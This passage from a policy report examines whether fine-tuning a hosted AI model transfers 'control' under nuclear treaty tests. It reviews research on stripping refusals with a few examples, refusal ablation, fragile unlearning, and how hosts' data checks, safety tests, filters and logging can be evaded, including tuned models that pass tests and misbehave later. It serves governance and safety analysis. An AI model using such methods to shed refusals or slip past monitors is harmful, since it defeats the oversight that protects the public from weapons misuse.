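Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with as many as 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed scores on the science questions, which depended on model size and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. A small training job had made the models' existing knowledge available without adding to it.

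The researchers multiplied the two figures to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". If the smallest and largest models each comply with 5% of requests before the change and 95% after it, the smallest goes from 0.03 to 0.52 (0.95 × 0.55) and the largest from 0.04 to 0.81 (0.95 × 0.85). The two score about the same with refusals in place, so testing only the original models would miss most of the difference between them. The second family they tested, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, showed the same pattern.

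The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend. Each science question has four options, so a model that complied with 95% of requests but guessed at random would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that their estimate may be too high, because a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. But nothing suggests that size by itself protects a model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same collapse of refusals in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights as in smaller ones.

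Another model rated the fine-tuned Llama models' answers to simple trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the loss was smaller in larger models. Refusal ablation, which suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly, left the quality of answers almost unchanged. Customers of a hosted model cannot use this method because they don't have access to the weights.

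People who have the weights use such tools widely. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the creator of one tool, Heretic, said it had produced more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads. A fine-tuning customer is somewhat worse off in this respect than someone who has the weights. The disadvantage may be slight for the largest models, judging by how little GPT-4 lost when it was fine-tuned in 2023.

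### Deleting the knowledge itself

One remedy is to remove the dangerous knowledge as well as the model's willingness to share it, so that a customer who stripped out the refusals would get little dangerous information. Developers can try this after training, by editing the finished model, or beforehand, by leaving the material out of the training data.

Editing a finished model to suppress harmful capabilities has not worked well so far. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK AI Security Institute observes that training on dozens of examples can undo current methods within minutes.

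*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test of capability removal. A method had to remove the chosen capability, keep it removed when someone attacked the model, and leave related skills intact. To avoid handling anything hazardous, Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins, such as facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to write programs in Perl. No method they tested met all three requirements.

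The edits hid some of the knowledge without removing it. In one set of tests, an edit reduced two models' accuracy at completing geographical facts to between 47% and 60%. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about possible answers, the models ranked the true answer first every time. The edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

When Proud and Fram edited every layer of a model, its ability to write working Perl fell sharply within a few training steps. In one run, the share of problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right moment. Several such runs damaged the model's ability in Bash, a similar language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. Editing a single layer met the target without excessive side effects in all five attempts, but each time, training on eight examples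 restored at least half of the lost performance.

Qi and colleagues removed refusals with as few as about eight examples. A model edited to delete a skill seems to keep most of what it needs to perform that skill, and a little training restores it. Proud and Fram tested harmless skills in models with at most 8 billion weights. Deletion might turn out differently for, say, virology in a much larger model, but for now a developer could hardly rely on it.

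Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous material from the text before training models on it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. The researchers report that methods applied after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

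Developers' results for their own defences call for some caution, because outsiders tend to get worse ones. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while the best result in tests by others was several hundred. Still, there is good reason to expect filtering to work better, because an attacker can't reveal what the model never learned and would have to supply the knowledge and train it in. Proud and Fram note that defenders can make this expensive but not impossible, since someone with enough computing power could train a whole new model.

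The expertise a customer gains by removing refusals therefore depends partly on whether the developer filtered the training data. Fine-tuning on a few examples may expose whatever an unfiltered model learned about pathogens, while a well-filtered model might answer willingly but with little expertise. Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering doesn't help with models that already exist.

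### Answering is not the same as helping

Most of these experiments count answers, but an answer can be useless. Fraser and colleagues describe a tuned model that was asked for insults to use on a relative. It replied with a vague sentence about the economy, which the automatic judge counted as carrying out the request. Hossain and colleagues found that some models scored as very harmful only after the attack had destroyed much of their general ability, so they set a limit on that loss.

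Lee and colleagues also found that harmful training removed nearly all of a model's outright refusals even when they locked some of its layers. But with the layers locked, a second judge rated 30% of the replies as safe even though they contained no standard refusal, up from 7% without the locking. Two thirds of those replies included a legal or ethical warning. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this benefit of locking the layers.

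Some of the best public evidence about real danger comes from OpenAI's tests of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, letting it practise with a web browser and on security exercises. The tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the tuned model had not reached that level.

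OpenAI had an interest in a result that allowed the release, but it also had the skill and computing power to make a serious attempt. The result supports the view that fine-tuning is limited by what the original model can do. Fine-tuning can still add ability, and customers pay for it because it can improve performance on their tasks. But when a job that removes refusals has only tens or hundreds of examples, it reveals ability the model already had, because so few examples can't teach it much. The reassurance about gpt-oss does not carry over to stronger models. If a host offers fine-tuning on a model that could give real help with a weapon, the model's refusals may be what keeps a customer from getting that help.

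Public tests have not covered fine-tuning of the latest closed frontier models. *Illusory Safety* (2025) lists the strongest closed models open to fine-tuning in early 2025 as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all generations behind the models of late 2026. Tests on open-weight models are more recent. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers in April 2026 used less than $500 of computing to fine-tune Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model. In the same evaluation, Kimi's abilities in sensitive fields were close to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

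Refusals have been easy to remove from every family of open-weight models that researchers have seriously attacked, and they would probably not be much harder to remove from the newest closed models for someone who had the weights. It is less certain that a customer could remove them through a host's fine-tuning service, because the host can inspect the training data and test the resulting model. Outsiders also have fewer chances to find out now that OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

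## What does the host keep when a customer fine-tunes on its servers?

A fine-tuning job changes the weights of one version of a model, but the host still decides whom to accept as a customer, what its filters screen for, what it logs and whether to keep that version running. The host therefore keeps considerable power over a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, although several of the host's checks work badly against a customer who tries to evade them.

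| The host's power | When it applies | Can fine-tuning undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | Before any job | No |
| Screening the training data | On upload | No, but disguised data may get through |
| Limiting the training settings | When the job starts | No |
| Testing the tuned model | Before first use | No, but a harmful model may still pass |
| Filtering requests and answers | During use | Not if the filter is separate from the model, though training may make answers harder for it to recognise |
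| Logging | During use | No, but the logs may become harder to interpret |
| Suspending the account | At any time | No |
| Deleting the tuned version | At any time | No |

### Before training starts

The host keeps the power to turn customers away, which no training file can change. Microsoft lets customers tune GPT-5 only by invitation, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide. A host can also give selected customers more access than the public gets. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, customers doing life-science research can apply for a less restricted version of its services.

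The host can also inspect the uploaded examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceed a set severity level, the job fails. Customers cannot change that level, even if they have adjusted the filters on their ordinary use of the service.

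OpenAI rejects files too, and its check seems to differ from its public moderation tool. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had refused a file as unsafe although the public tool flagged nothing in it, even at a very sensitive setting. The customer had successfully fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same file. This is only one account, but it suggests that customers cannot fully test their files against the host's check in advance.

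The UK AI Security Institute found that checking training data does not reliably stop a determined customer. Hosts might do better by investigating the whole fine-tuning job. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that does this on attacks that basic data moderation missed. At its best, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones.

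That is a real improvement, but a host would still find the agent awkward to use. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, of which ten are malicious. The agent would catch five or six of those and also flag about 100 jobs from honest customers. If the host blocked every flagged job, it would block about 18 legitimate jobs for each malicious one. Staff could review the flagged jobs instead, which seems affordable at this scale, but the four or five malicious jobs the agent missed would still get through.

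Limits on training settings protect less than they might appear to. According to its guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft lets customers choose the number of passes through the data, how many examples the model processes at a time, and how strongly each step changes the weights. Microsoft requires at least ten examples but tells customers that so few won't noticeably influence the model's responses. Qi and colleagues used ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so Microsoft's claim is wrong about refusals, though it may be right about teaching a model a new task.

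Microsoft also pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when they reach $5,000. In these jobs, the customer supplies tasks and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can resume a paused job, and Microsoft then applies no further spending limit. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills, but removing a model's refusals can cost far less than $5,000 and so never trigger it.

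### Testing the tuned model

A host can test a fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, so it doesn't have to guess from the training data what the model has learned. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, violence and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

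None of the 13 categories is specifically about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or about hacking. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. OpenAI's example is shoplifting. OpenAI may ask about weapons under that category, but a treaty inspector reading its published description would have little reason to treat a pass as evidence that the model would refuse to help with a weapon.

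Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content. The customer has no control over the threshold for deployment. Microsoft records only whether the model passes, and does not store the training data in connection with these tests. That protects the customer's privacy but leaves less for an investigator to examine if the model later causes harm.

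The test results can be inconsistent. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that one model had passed OpenAI's tests but a second, trained on the same data with the same settings, had failed. According to the reply, OpenAI had updated its system to prevent this from happening again. Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed can also affect a model's safety score, but the customer said both models used the same seed, so a change in the tests seems the more likely cause.

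A customer can't use fine-tuning to switch off the safety tests, but may be able to train a model that passes them and misbehaves later. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* included attacks that got past both the data check and the safety tests, and its auditing agent detected some of them. The agent did poorly when a customer with harmless intentions had slightly weakened a model's safety by accident.

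Hosts also decide how much testing to promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework for catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's fine-tuning service still runs the 13 tests, but these mostly check for breaches of its content policies, while the framework was about catastrophic risks.

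### While the model is running

Once the customer starts using the model, how much control the host keeps depends on which protections are inside the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty measures for governing AI models in use and rates many of them against a person who fine-tunes a model to evade them. Anyone who can retrain the weights can remove behaviour trained into them. Rules in the surrounding software, such as limits on which tools a model may use, can survive unless the fine-tuner also controls that software. The fine-tuner cannot disable separate classifiers, rate limits or account suspension unless they control the whole platform.

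Ansari's ratings are more pessimistic than this account. Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against fine-tuners of medium or high capability. Sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), automatic policy rules and emergency shutdown are rated as partial against a medium-capability fine-tuner and inadequate against a highly capable one. The ratings are lower because Ansari rated each measure as a whole, assuming that the fine-tuner could get round it through the model, and gave no credit for external parts that might survive. Counting those parts would raise some of the ratings.

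The host's controls outside the model should count in hosted fine-tuning, because the customer can change the weights but has no access to the machine that runs them. The written account is therefore a better guide than the ratings, except on filtering. Even an external classifier has to detect harmful text, and a customer may be able to train a model whose harmful answers look innocent.

Measures that establish which model is running work better. Ansari rates reporting test results as adequate against fine-tuners at every level of capability, because the tests should reveal that the model has changed. But the paper marks this rating for reconsideration, since a capable adversary could skip the tests, publish only the good results or submit a different model. A fine-tuning customer is less able to do these things when the host stores the model and runs the tests.

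A filter is only a power the host keeps if the customer can't turn it off, and companies differ on this. Ansari compares four of them:

- Amazon sells its filter as a paid layer that customers configure.
- OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers have to call separately.
- Google lets customers set one of five blocking thresholds for each of four kinds of harm.
- Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, and a safeguards team handles cases that need escalation.

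According to its documentation, Microsoft applies default safety policies, including content filters, to all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, a speech transcription model. A government that simply required "output filtering" would get quite different protection from each company.

OpenAI also runs a stricter system without the customer's involvement. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. It can also hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, or block one user of a customer's app without blocking the customer. For now, OpenAI may restrict or block users over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

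OpenAI says these classifiers cover GPT-5 and later models, but the models customers can fine-tune are mainly from the older GPT-4.1 family. The published evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI's strongest monitoring does not extend to its fine-tuning service. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, and it may also monitor requests to them in ways it has not described.

The host also controls logging. OpenAI's main programming interface stores a model's responses for 30 days by default, so the company has some chance of working out what happened after a complaint. But a customer can affect what the logs reveal. Ansari notes that a fine-tuner can train a model away from reasoning that people can follow, which would leave an investigator with the model's answers but no useful record of how it reached them. Privacy law may also limit how closely hosts can monitor customers.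 In Ansari's view, monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it is unsettled whether existing laws allow detailed enough monitoring.

The host's strongest powers are suspension and deletion. They work however thoroughly the customer has retrained the model, because the customer has no copy of it. Hosts already use these powers for routine maintenance. Microsoft shuts down the running copy of a tuned model after 15 days without requests, but keeps the model and lets the customer restart it. OpenAI promises on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons.

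Both powers depend on the host noticing a problem, and neither lets the host take back an answer the customer has already received. A suspension the following week would be too late if the danger is a single set of instructions, but much more useful if the customer needs the model's help for months, as a weapons programme might.

### Defences during and after tuning

Hosts can also change how they tune a model, so that it keeps its refusals or regains them afterwards. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tested a method that combines filtering with guidance from a second model. They first trained this "teacher" on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Then they averaged its internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

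*R* = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result, *R*, is a direction that separates the two groups. When a customer uploads data, the method compares the teacher's internal numbers for each request with *R* and discards the example if the two directions are too similar. It then takes a model that has had no refusal training and trains it on the remaining examples, while also training it to imitate the teacher's refusals on a separate set of safety data.

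In one test, the customer's data contained 1,000 examples, half harmful and half school mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test requests. With the new method, it did so for 0.9%, and accuracy on the mathematics rose from 37.1% to 44.8%.

Filtering produced most of the safety improvement. When Ham and colleagues kept the ordinary training but removed harmful examples with a different filter, harmful answers fell to 1.5%. The teacher's guidance mainly helped the model learn the customer's task.

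This experiment was an easy test for the filter, because the harmful examples were openly harmful and came from the same public collection that the researchers had used to train the teacher, though they were not the same examples. The teacher flagged at least 99.9% of them. It was less accurate on some other collections, and it removed 23% of the harmless examples in a set of general instructions, which a paying customer would probably notice. The method looks effective against careless customers and unsophisticated attackers, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well it works against customers who disguise their data.

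A host can also repair a model after the customer's job has finished. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the direction associated with refusal in the original model and write it back into the tuned one. For a grid of weights *W*, the repaired grid is

*W*′ = *W* + *α r rᵀ W̃*

Here *r* is the original model's refusal direction, *W̃* is the part of the grid most active on harmful requests, and *α* sets the strength of the repair. A harmful request should activate *W̃* strongly and push the model towards refusing, while the repair should hardly affect the model's response to a harmless one. This depends on the tuned model still recognising harmful requests, and Cao and colleagues found that it does.

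The results varied widely between models. A version of Google's Gemma 2 that others had tuned for finance complied with 102 of 142 harmful finance requests before the repair and 10 afterwards. Its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose by 1.3 percentage points, and its score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%. A finance version of Llama 2 went only from 12 harmful answers to 10, and the repair left it exactly as vulnerable as before to one of the automated attacks the researchers tried.

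Chhabra and colleagues tested models tuned for medicine, law or finance, but none deliberately trained to stop refusing. They also had to adjust the settings for each model. A customer might undo the repair by fine-tuning the model again, so the host would probably need to reapply it after every job. Still, a hosted customer can't skip the repair, whereas someone who holds the weights can.

These methods protect a model's refusals, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a customer from teaching it something new. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, warns that people can get around limits on a model's knowledge by adding the missing material during fine-tuning or use. So a host that fine-tunes only models without dangerous knowledge still has to monitor what customers put in.

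### What customers could tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models run until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI set the retirement date at 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

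OpenAI gave a commercial reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted passages do not mention safety. The closure still shows that a customer's ability to modify a model depends on the host, since OpenAI is ending that ability for everyone by changing its policy.

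But Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models. It announced in February 2026 that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Its documentation from May and June lists several other models.

| Host | Models open to tuning | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Recent users of tuned models, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Customers generally |
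| Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | Invited customers |
| Microsoft | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b | Customers generally, as a preview |

Microsoft moved GPT-5 tuning out of private preview in May 2026 but kept the invitation requirement. Invited customers can tune only an old version of GPT-5, which OpenAI is due to remove from its own service on 11 December 2026. The public cannot tune any of OpenAI's current frontier models through either company, and Sawers reports that OpenAI has confirmed it won't add new models to its fine-tuning service before the service closes.

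The position is less clear for Google and Anthropic. Sawers wrote in May that business customers could still tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's, but did not name the versions. The Claude model that customers could tune in early 2025, Claude 3 Haiku, was the smallest of its generation. If that pattern has held, hosts mainly offer fine-tuning on models that are old, small or both. That would limit the danger for now, but no treaty or law requires hosts to restrict fine-tuning to such models.

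Microsoft's customers cannot download the tuned weights. They can copy saved versions of a tuned model from one subscription to another, but the copies stay within Microsoft's service.

### When the host did not build the model

When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft accepts the customer, checks the data, tests the resulting model and runs it. OpenAI may have some influence through its contract with Microsoft, but in daily operation Microsoft, as the host, controls whether the model is shut off.

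The developer of an open-weight model has even less control. When a customer tunes Llama or Qwen on Microsoft's servers, Meta and Alibaba have no technical means of stopping it. The same is true when someone alters an open-weight model at home and then rents computers from a cloud company to run it. The cloud company can shut the model down if it knows what its customer is running, but the developer can only ask it to do so.

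A shutdown also achieves less with these models. If Microsoft deletes a customer's tuned version of GPT-4.1, the customer still has the training file but needs another host that offers GPT-4.1 and will accept the job. If Microsoft deletes a tuned version of Llama, the customer can download the original again and repeat the training elsewhere, perhaps within hours. A government could repeat the training on its own computers, where no commercial host could stop it. Ansari finds none of the twenty measures adequate against a state that runs its own infrastructure.

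## Does the customer have effective control of the model?

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can change how it answers dangerous requests, but the host decides whether it runs. Whether the customer has control depends on which of the three tests of nuclear control a treaty adopts. The customer has control under the participation test but not under the possession test. Under the concurrent-decision test, the answer depends on whether the supplier must approve each use or need only be able to prevent it, which the American negotiators never settled.

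### How the tests apply to a model

The possession test carries over easily: control passes when the customer holds the weights.

The participation test needs to be narrower for AI. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have barred non-nuclear states from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Every paying user of a chatbot takes part in its use, so the same wording in an AI treaty would forbid ordinary subscriptions. A workable test would be whether the customer shares in decisions about how the model behaves.

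Hood quotes a British delegate who defined proliferation as gaining the capability to fire nuclear weapons without the "explicit and concurrent decision" of a nuclear state. Applying this concurrent-decision test to a model requires an equivalent of firing, and the closest is getting an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Control then passes when the customer can get such answers without a new decision by the host. This could mean that the host keeps control only if it must approve each answer (the approval reading), or as long as it could step in and stop them (the veto reading). The word "explicit" favours the approval reading, since a host that merely fails to object has not explicitly decided anything.

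Applying the analysis of warheads to AI models is this report's own idea, and so are the conclusions that follow from it. Hood and the historians of the treaty wrote about nuclear weapons, and writers on control of AI models argue in other terms.

### Who holds which power

| Customer's power | Ordinary use | Hosted tuning, outside filters on | Hosted tuning, outside filters off | Vetted access to a version with fewer safeguards | Delivery of the weights |
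|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | While the host allows it | While the host allows it | While the host allows it | While the host allows it | Yes |
| Change its behaviour | Only by wording requests | Yes, if the host accepts the job | Yes, if the host accepts the job | Only as far as the supplier agrees | Yes |
| Remove refusals | Sometimes, for one conversation | Often | Often | The supplier has removed some | Yes |
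| Switch off outside filters | No | No | Yes, or the host has done it | Only as far as the supplier agrees | Yes |
| Copy the model | No | No | No | No, if someone else hosts it | Yes |
| Continue after the supplier objects | No | No | No | Depends on who hosts it | Yes |

When the filters are off, a fine-tuning customer has most of the power over what the model answers and almost none over whether it keeps running. Someone who receives the weights controls both. They can also compress the model to run on cheaper machines, build it into an agent with access to tools, or pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that they can do this without the developer's knowledge.

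The vetted-access column is the hardest to fill, because the model's supplier may not host it. One example is Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national-security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Department of War has used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed some activities that Anthropic's commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

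Those prohibitions were "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Software scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not intervene. Anthropic therefore had little more technical power over this customer than if it had handed over the weights, though the companies running the platforms may have had more. OpenAI's less restricted service for life scientists is much closer to ordinary use, because OpenAI can still cut off a customer.

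Applied to the five arrangements, the tests give these results:

| Does control pass to the customer? | Possession test | Concurrent-decision test | Participation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | No | No, while the refusals hold | No |
| Hosted tuning, filters on | No | Approval reading: disputable. Veto reading: no | Yes |
| Hosted tuning, filters off | No | Approval reading: yes. Veto reading: no | Yes |
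| Vetted access | No, if someone else hosts it | Approval reading: yes, unless advance approval counts. Veto reading: depends on who hosts it | Yes, if the customer negotiates the limits |
| Delivery of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A customer can get the same answers through vetted access to a less restricted model or through hosted fine-tuning, but the supplier makes a different decision in each case. A supplier that offers a less restricted version has chosen which refusals to relax, and for whom. A supplier that accepts a training file has approved a fine-tuning job, perhaps without knowing that it would remove the model's refusals. If approval in advance counts as a concurrent decision, it is much more convincing to say that the approval covers the dangerous answers a vetted customer gets than those a fine-tuning customer gets.

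### A worked case

Suppose a treaty copies the nuclear wording and makes each party responsible for the companies on its territory. A company that hosts a model in a member state then sells fine-tuning access to a laboratory owned by the government of a non-member state.

The laboratory uploads 100 examples, the automatic checks pass them, and the host starts the job. Under the participation test, control has already transferred, because the laboratory is helping to decide how a version of the model will behave. Under the other two tests it has not, because the laboratory has no weights and the retrained model does not exist yet.

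After training, the new version answers almost every dangerous request. The laboratory still doesn't have the weights, so the result of the possession test is unchanged. The result of the concurrent-decision test now depends on the host's automated filter. Suppose the filter blocks 60 of every 100 dangerous answers. The laboratory doesn't control those 60 on either the veto reading or the approval reading. The other 40 get through because the filter doesn't flag them. On the veto reading, the host still controls those 40, since it could tighten the filter or close the account. On the approval reading, the laboratory controls them, unless the filter's failure to flag an answer counts as a decision.

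The American definition of 1966 referred to the "right or ability" to fire, and it is unclear whether an ability that works four times in ten is enough. The laboratory can improve its odds by rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). A filter that lets this many requests through is a poor substitute for a veto, although real attempts would probably succeed less often, because the filter may react to the subject rather than the wording, and every blocked answer gives the host another reason to look at the account.

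Later, the host notices and suspends the account. The laboratory can no longer run the model, so it has no control under any of the tests. It keeps its training file and the answers it has already received.

The suspension does not necessarily cure a breach, because Article I forbids the act of transferring control. A nuclear state that lent out a warhead for a month would have broken Article I even if it got the warhead back. So the host's government has been in breach since the job was accepted under the participation test, or since a dangerous answer could first get through under the approval reading. Under the possession test or the veto reading, it was never in breach.

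### The case for control

The host of a model usually makes no decision about individual requests. A program runs the model and returns the answer without any employee knowing about the request. American warheads in Europe had locks that made them unusable until the president released them, but a hosted model is available until somebody finds a reason to block access. On this original argument, the customer controls the model because automatic consent to every request is not a decision.

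But people make decisions through machines. A bank sets the conditions under which its cash machines pay out, and a program checks each withdrawal against them. Nobody thinks the customers control the vault. Similarly, a host's filter may apply a decision the host has already made about a class of requests. This reply seems right as long as a filter checks for the danger in question. If the filters are off, the program has no rule to apply, and the host's only relevant decision was to accept the training job.

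Another argument that the customer has control is that the host cannot recall answers it has delivered. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) makes a similar point about publishing models: whoever shares information cannot later revoke it, and recipients can easily pass it on. He adds that instructions for using a technology can rarely be limited to good uses. Shevlane uses these points to argue for hosting models instead of releasing them, but they also apply to what a hosted model writes. If a model has given a customer working instructions for a weapon, closing the account does not retrieve them.

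US export law may already cover some of an AI model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between control of a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it. The export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use the items they cover, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes.

This is a good reason to worry about dangerous answers, but a weaker reason to say that the customer controls the model, because an ordinary user who uses a trick to get one forbidden answer from a model also keeps that answer.

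An American ruling gives some indirect support to the view that customers control the models they fine-tune. The Department of War excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch", but the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and treated this as manipulating the product's function. If training a model counts as manipulating its function, a customer who fine-tunes a model also manipulates its function.

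That last step is this report's own inference, and a treaty lawyer should not rely heavily on it. The statute concerns risks to the government as a buyer and does not define control. The ruling may also be overturned. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

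### The case against control

Published authors have mostly argued that the host keeps control. Shevlane distinguishes a model as information, which people can copy and share, from a model as a tool, which they can use without having a copy. A hosted service provides the model as a tool. Shevlane thought such a service could even include fine-tuning "at arm's length", with the developer vetting each proposed change. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise considers tuning through a host generally less powerful than tuning a downloaded model, partly because the host can filter the data and may stop supporting the version the customer relies on.

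Shevlane's argument depends on the vetting, however. In *Structured access*, the limits on modifying a model are meant to protect the limits on using it. Some limits on use are in the model, such as its refusals, and others are in the surrounding service, such as rules about who may have an account. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals while leaving the rest in place. Researchers have repeatedly got harmful training data past hosts' checks, so a host cannot assume that its vetting protects the refusals. The host keeps the control that Shevlane describes only if the surrounding service can prevent the misuse that the refusals used to prevent.

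A fine-tuning customer also needs the host's computers for every request, and the host can cut off access immediately. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how ordinary customers were affected when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide under a US government order in June 2026. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and firms that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. It seems wrong to say that any of these customers had controlled the models before the shutdown.

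In that case Anthropic knew what it had to switch off. When a customer hides its misuse, the host first has to notice it. OpenAI usually takes more than seven days to cut off an organisation that keeps sending GPT-5 high-risk requests, and a customer sending one a minute could send 10,080 in a week. The host can stop the model at once, but the customer keeps getting answers until the host does so.

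The customer also lacks full control over the model it has made. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that modifies someone else's model may know too little about the original to identify the risks it has created, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. A laboratory that removes a model's refusals might find that the new model gives confident but wrong answers, and be unable to examine the weights to find out why.

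On balance, the host keeps effective control if it has filters that work against the relevant danger and checks its logs quickly. If the filters are off and nobody is checking the logs, the customer has effective control of what the model answers until the host notices. Under the veto reading, the host has control in both situations. This is a serious weakness, because the host may have no occasion to use its veto. The approval reading distinguishes the two situations better, provided that an automatic filter counts as a decision only when it checks for the relevant danger.

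### Is hosted tuning assistance instead?

Drafters might avoid this dispute by treating hosted fine-tuning as assistance. They could borrow from Article I's separate promise not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, or to gain control over them. A fine-tuning host does assist the customer in the everyday sense. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning* calls tuning through a host more "beginner-friendly" than tuning a downloaded model, because the service supplies the computing power and training code, and the customer only has to learn a few commands.

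In the worked case, this approach gives a clearer result than any of the tests. The host helps the laboratory by running the training job, no matter who controls the finished model or how soon the suspension comes. The promise applies even if the laboratory's government has not joined the treaty, because it covers help to "any" non-nuclear-weapon state.

One proposal also separates the two problems, though it does not mention Article I's promise on assistance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a group of allied states that build a frontier model together and pass it to licensed organisations, which may fine-tune it for their own countries. Monitors would check that nobody copied or transferred the model, and would also check for fine-tuning that gave it dangerous capabilities. The proposal compares this with monitoring nuclear power plants so that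 nobody diverts their uranium or plutonium.

However, the nuclear wording on assistance has gaps that matter for AI. Unlike the ban on transfer, it covers only assistance to non-nuclear-weapon states. If the laboratory belonged to a private company or a criminal group, the host's government could argue that it had not assisted a state. It could also argue that the wording did not cover a customer state that already had its own frontier models.

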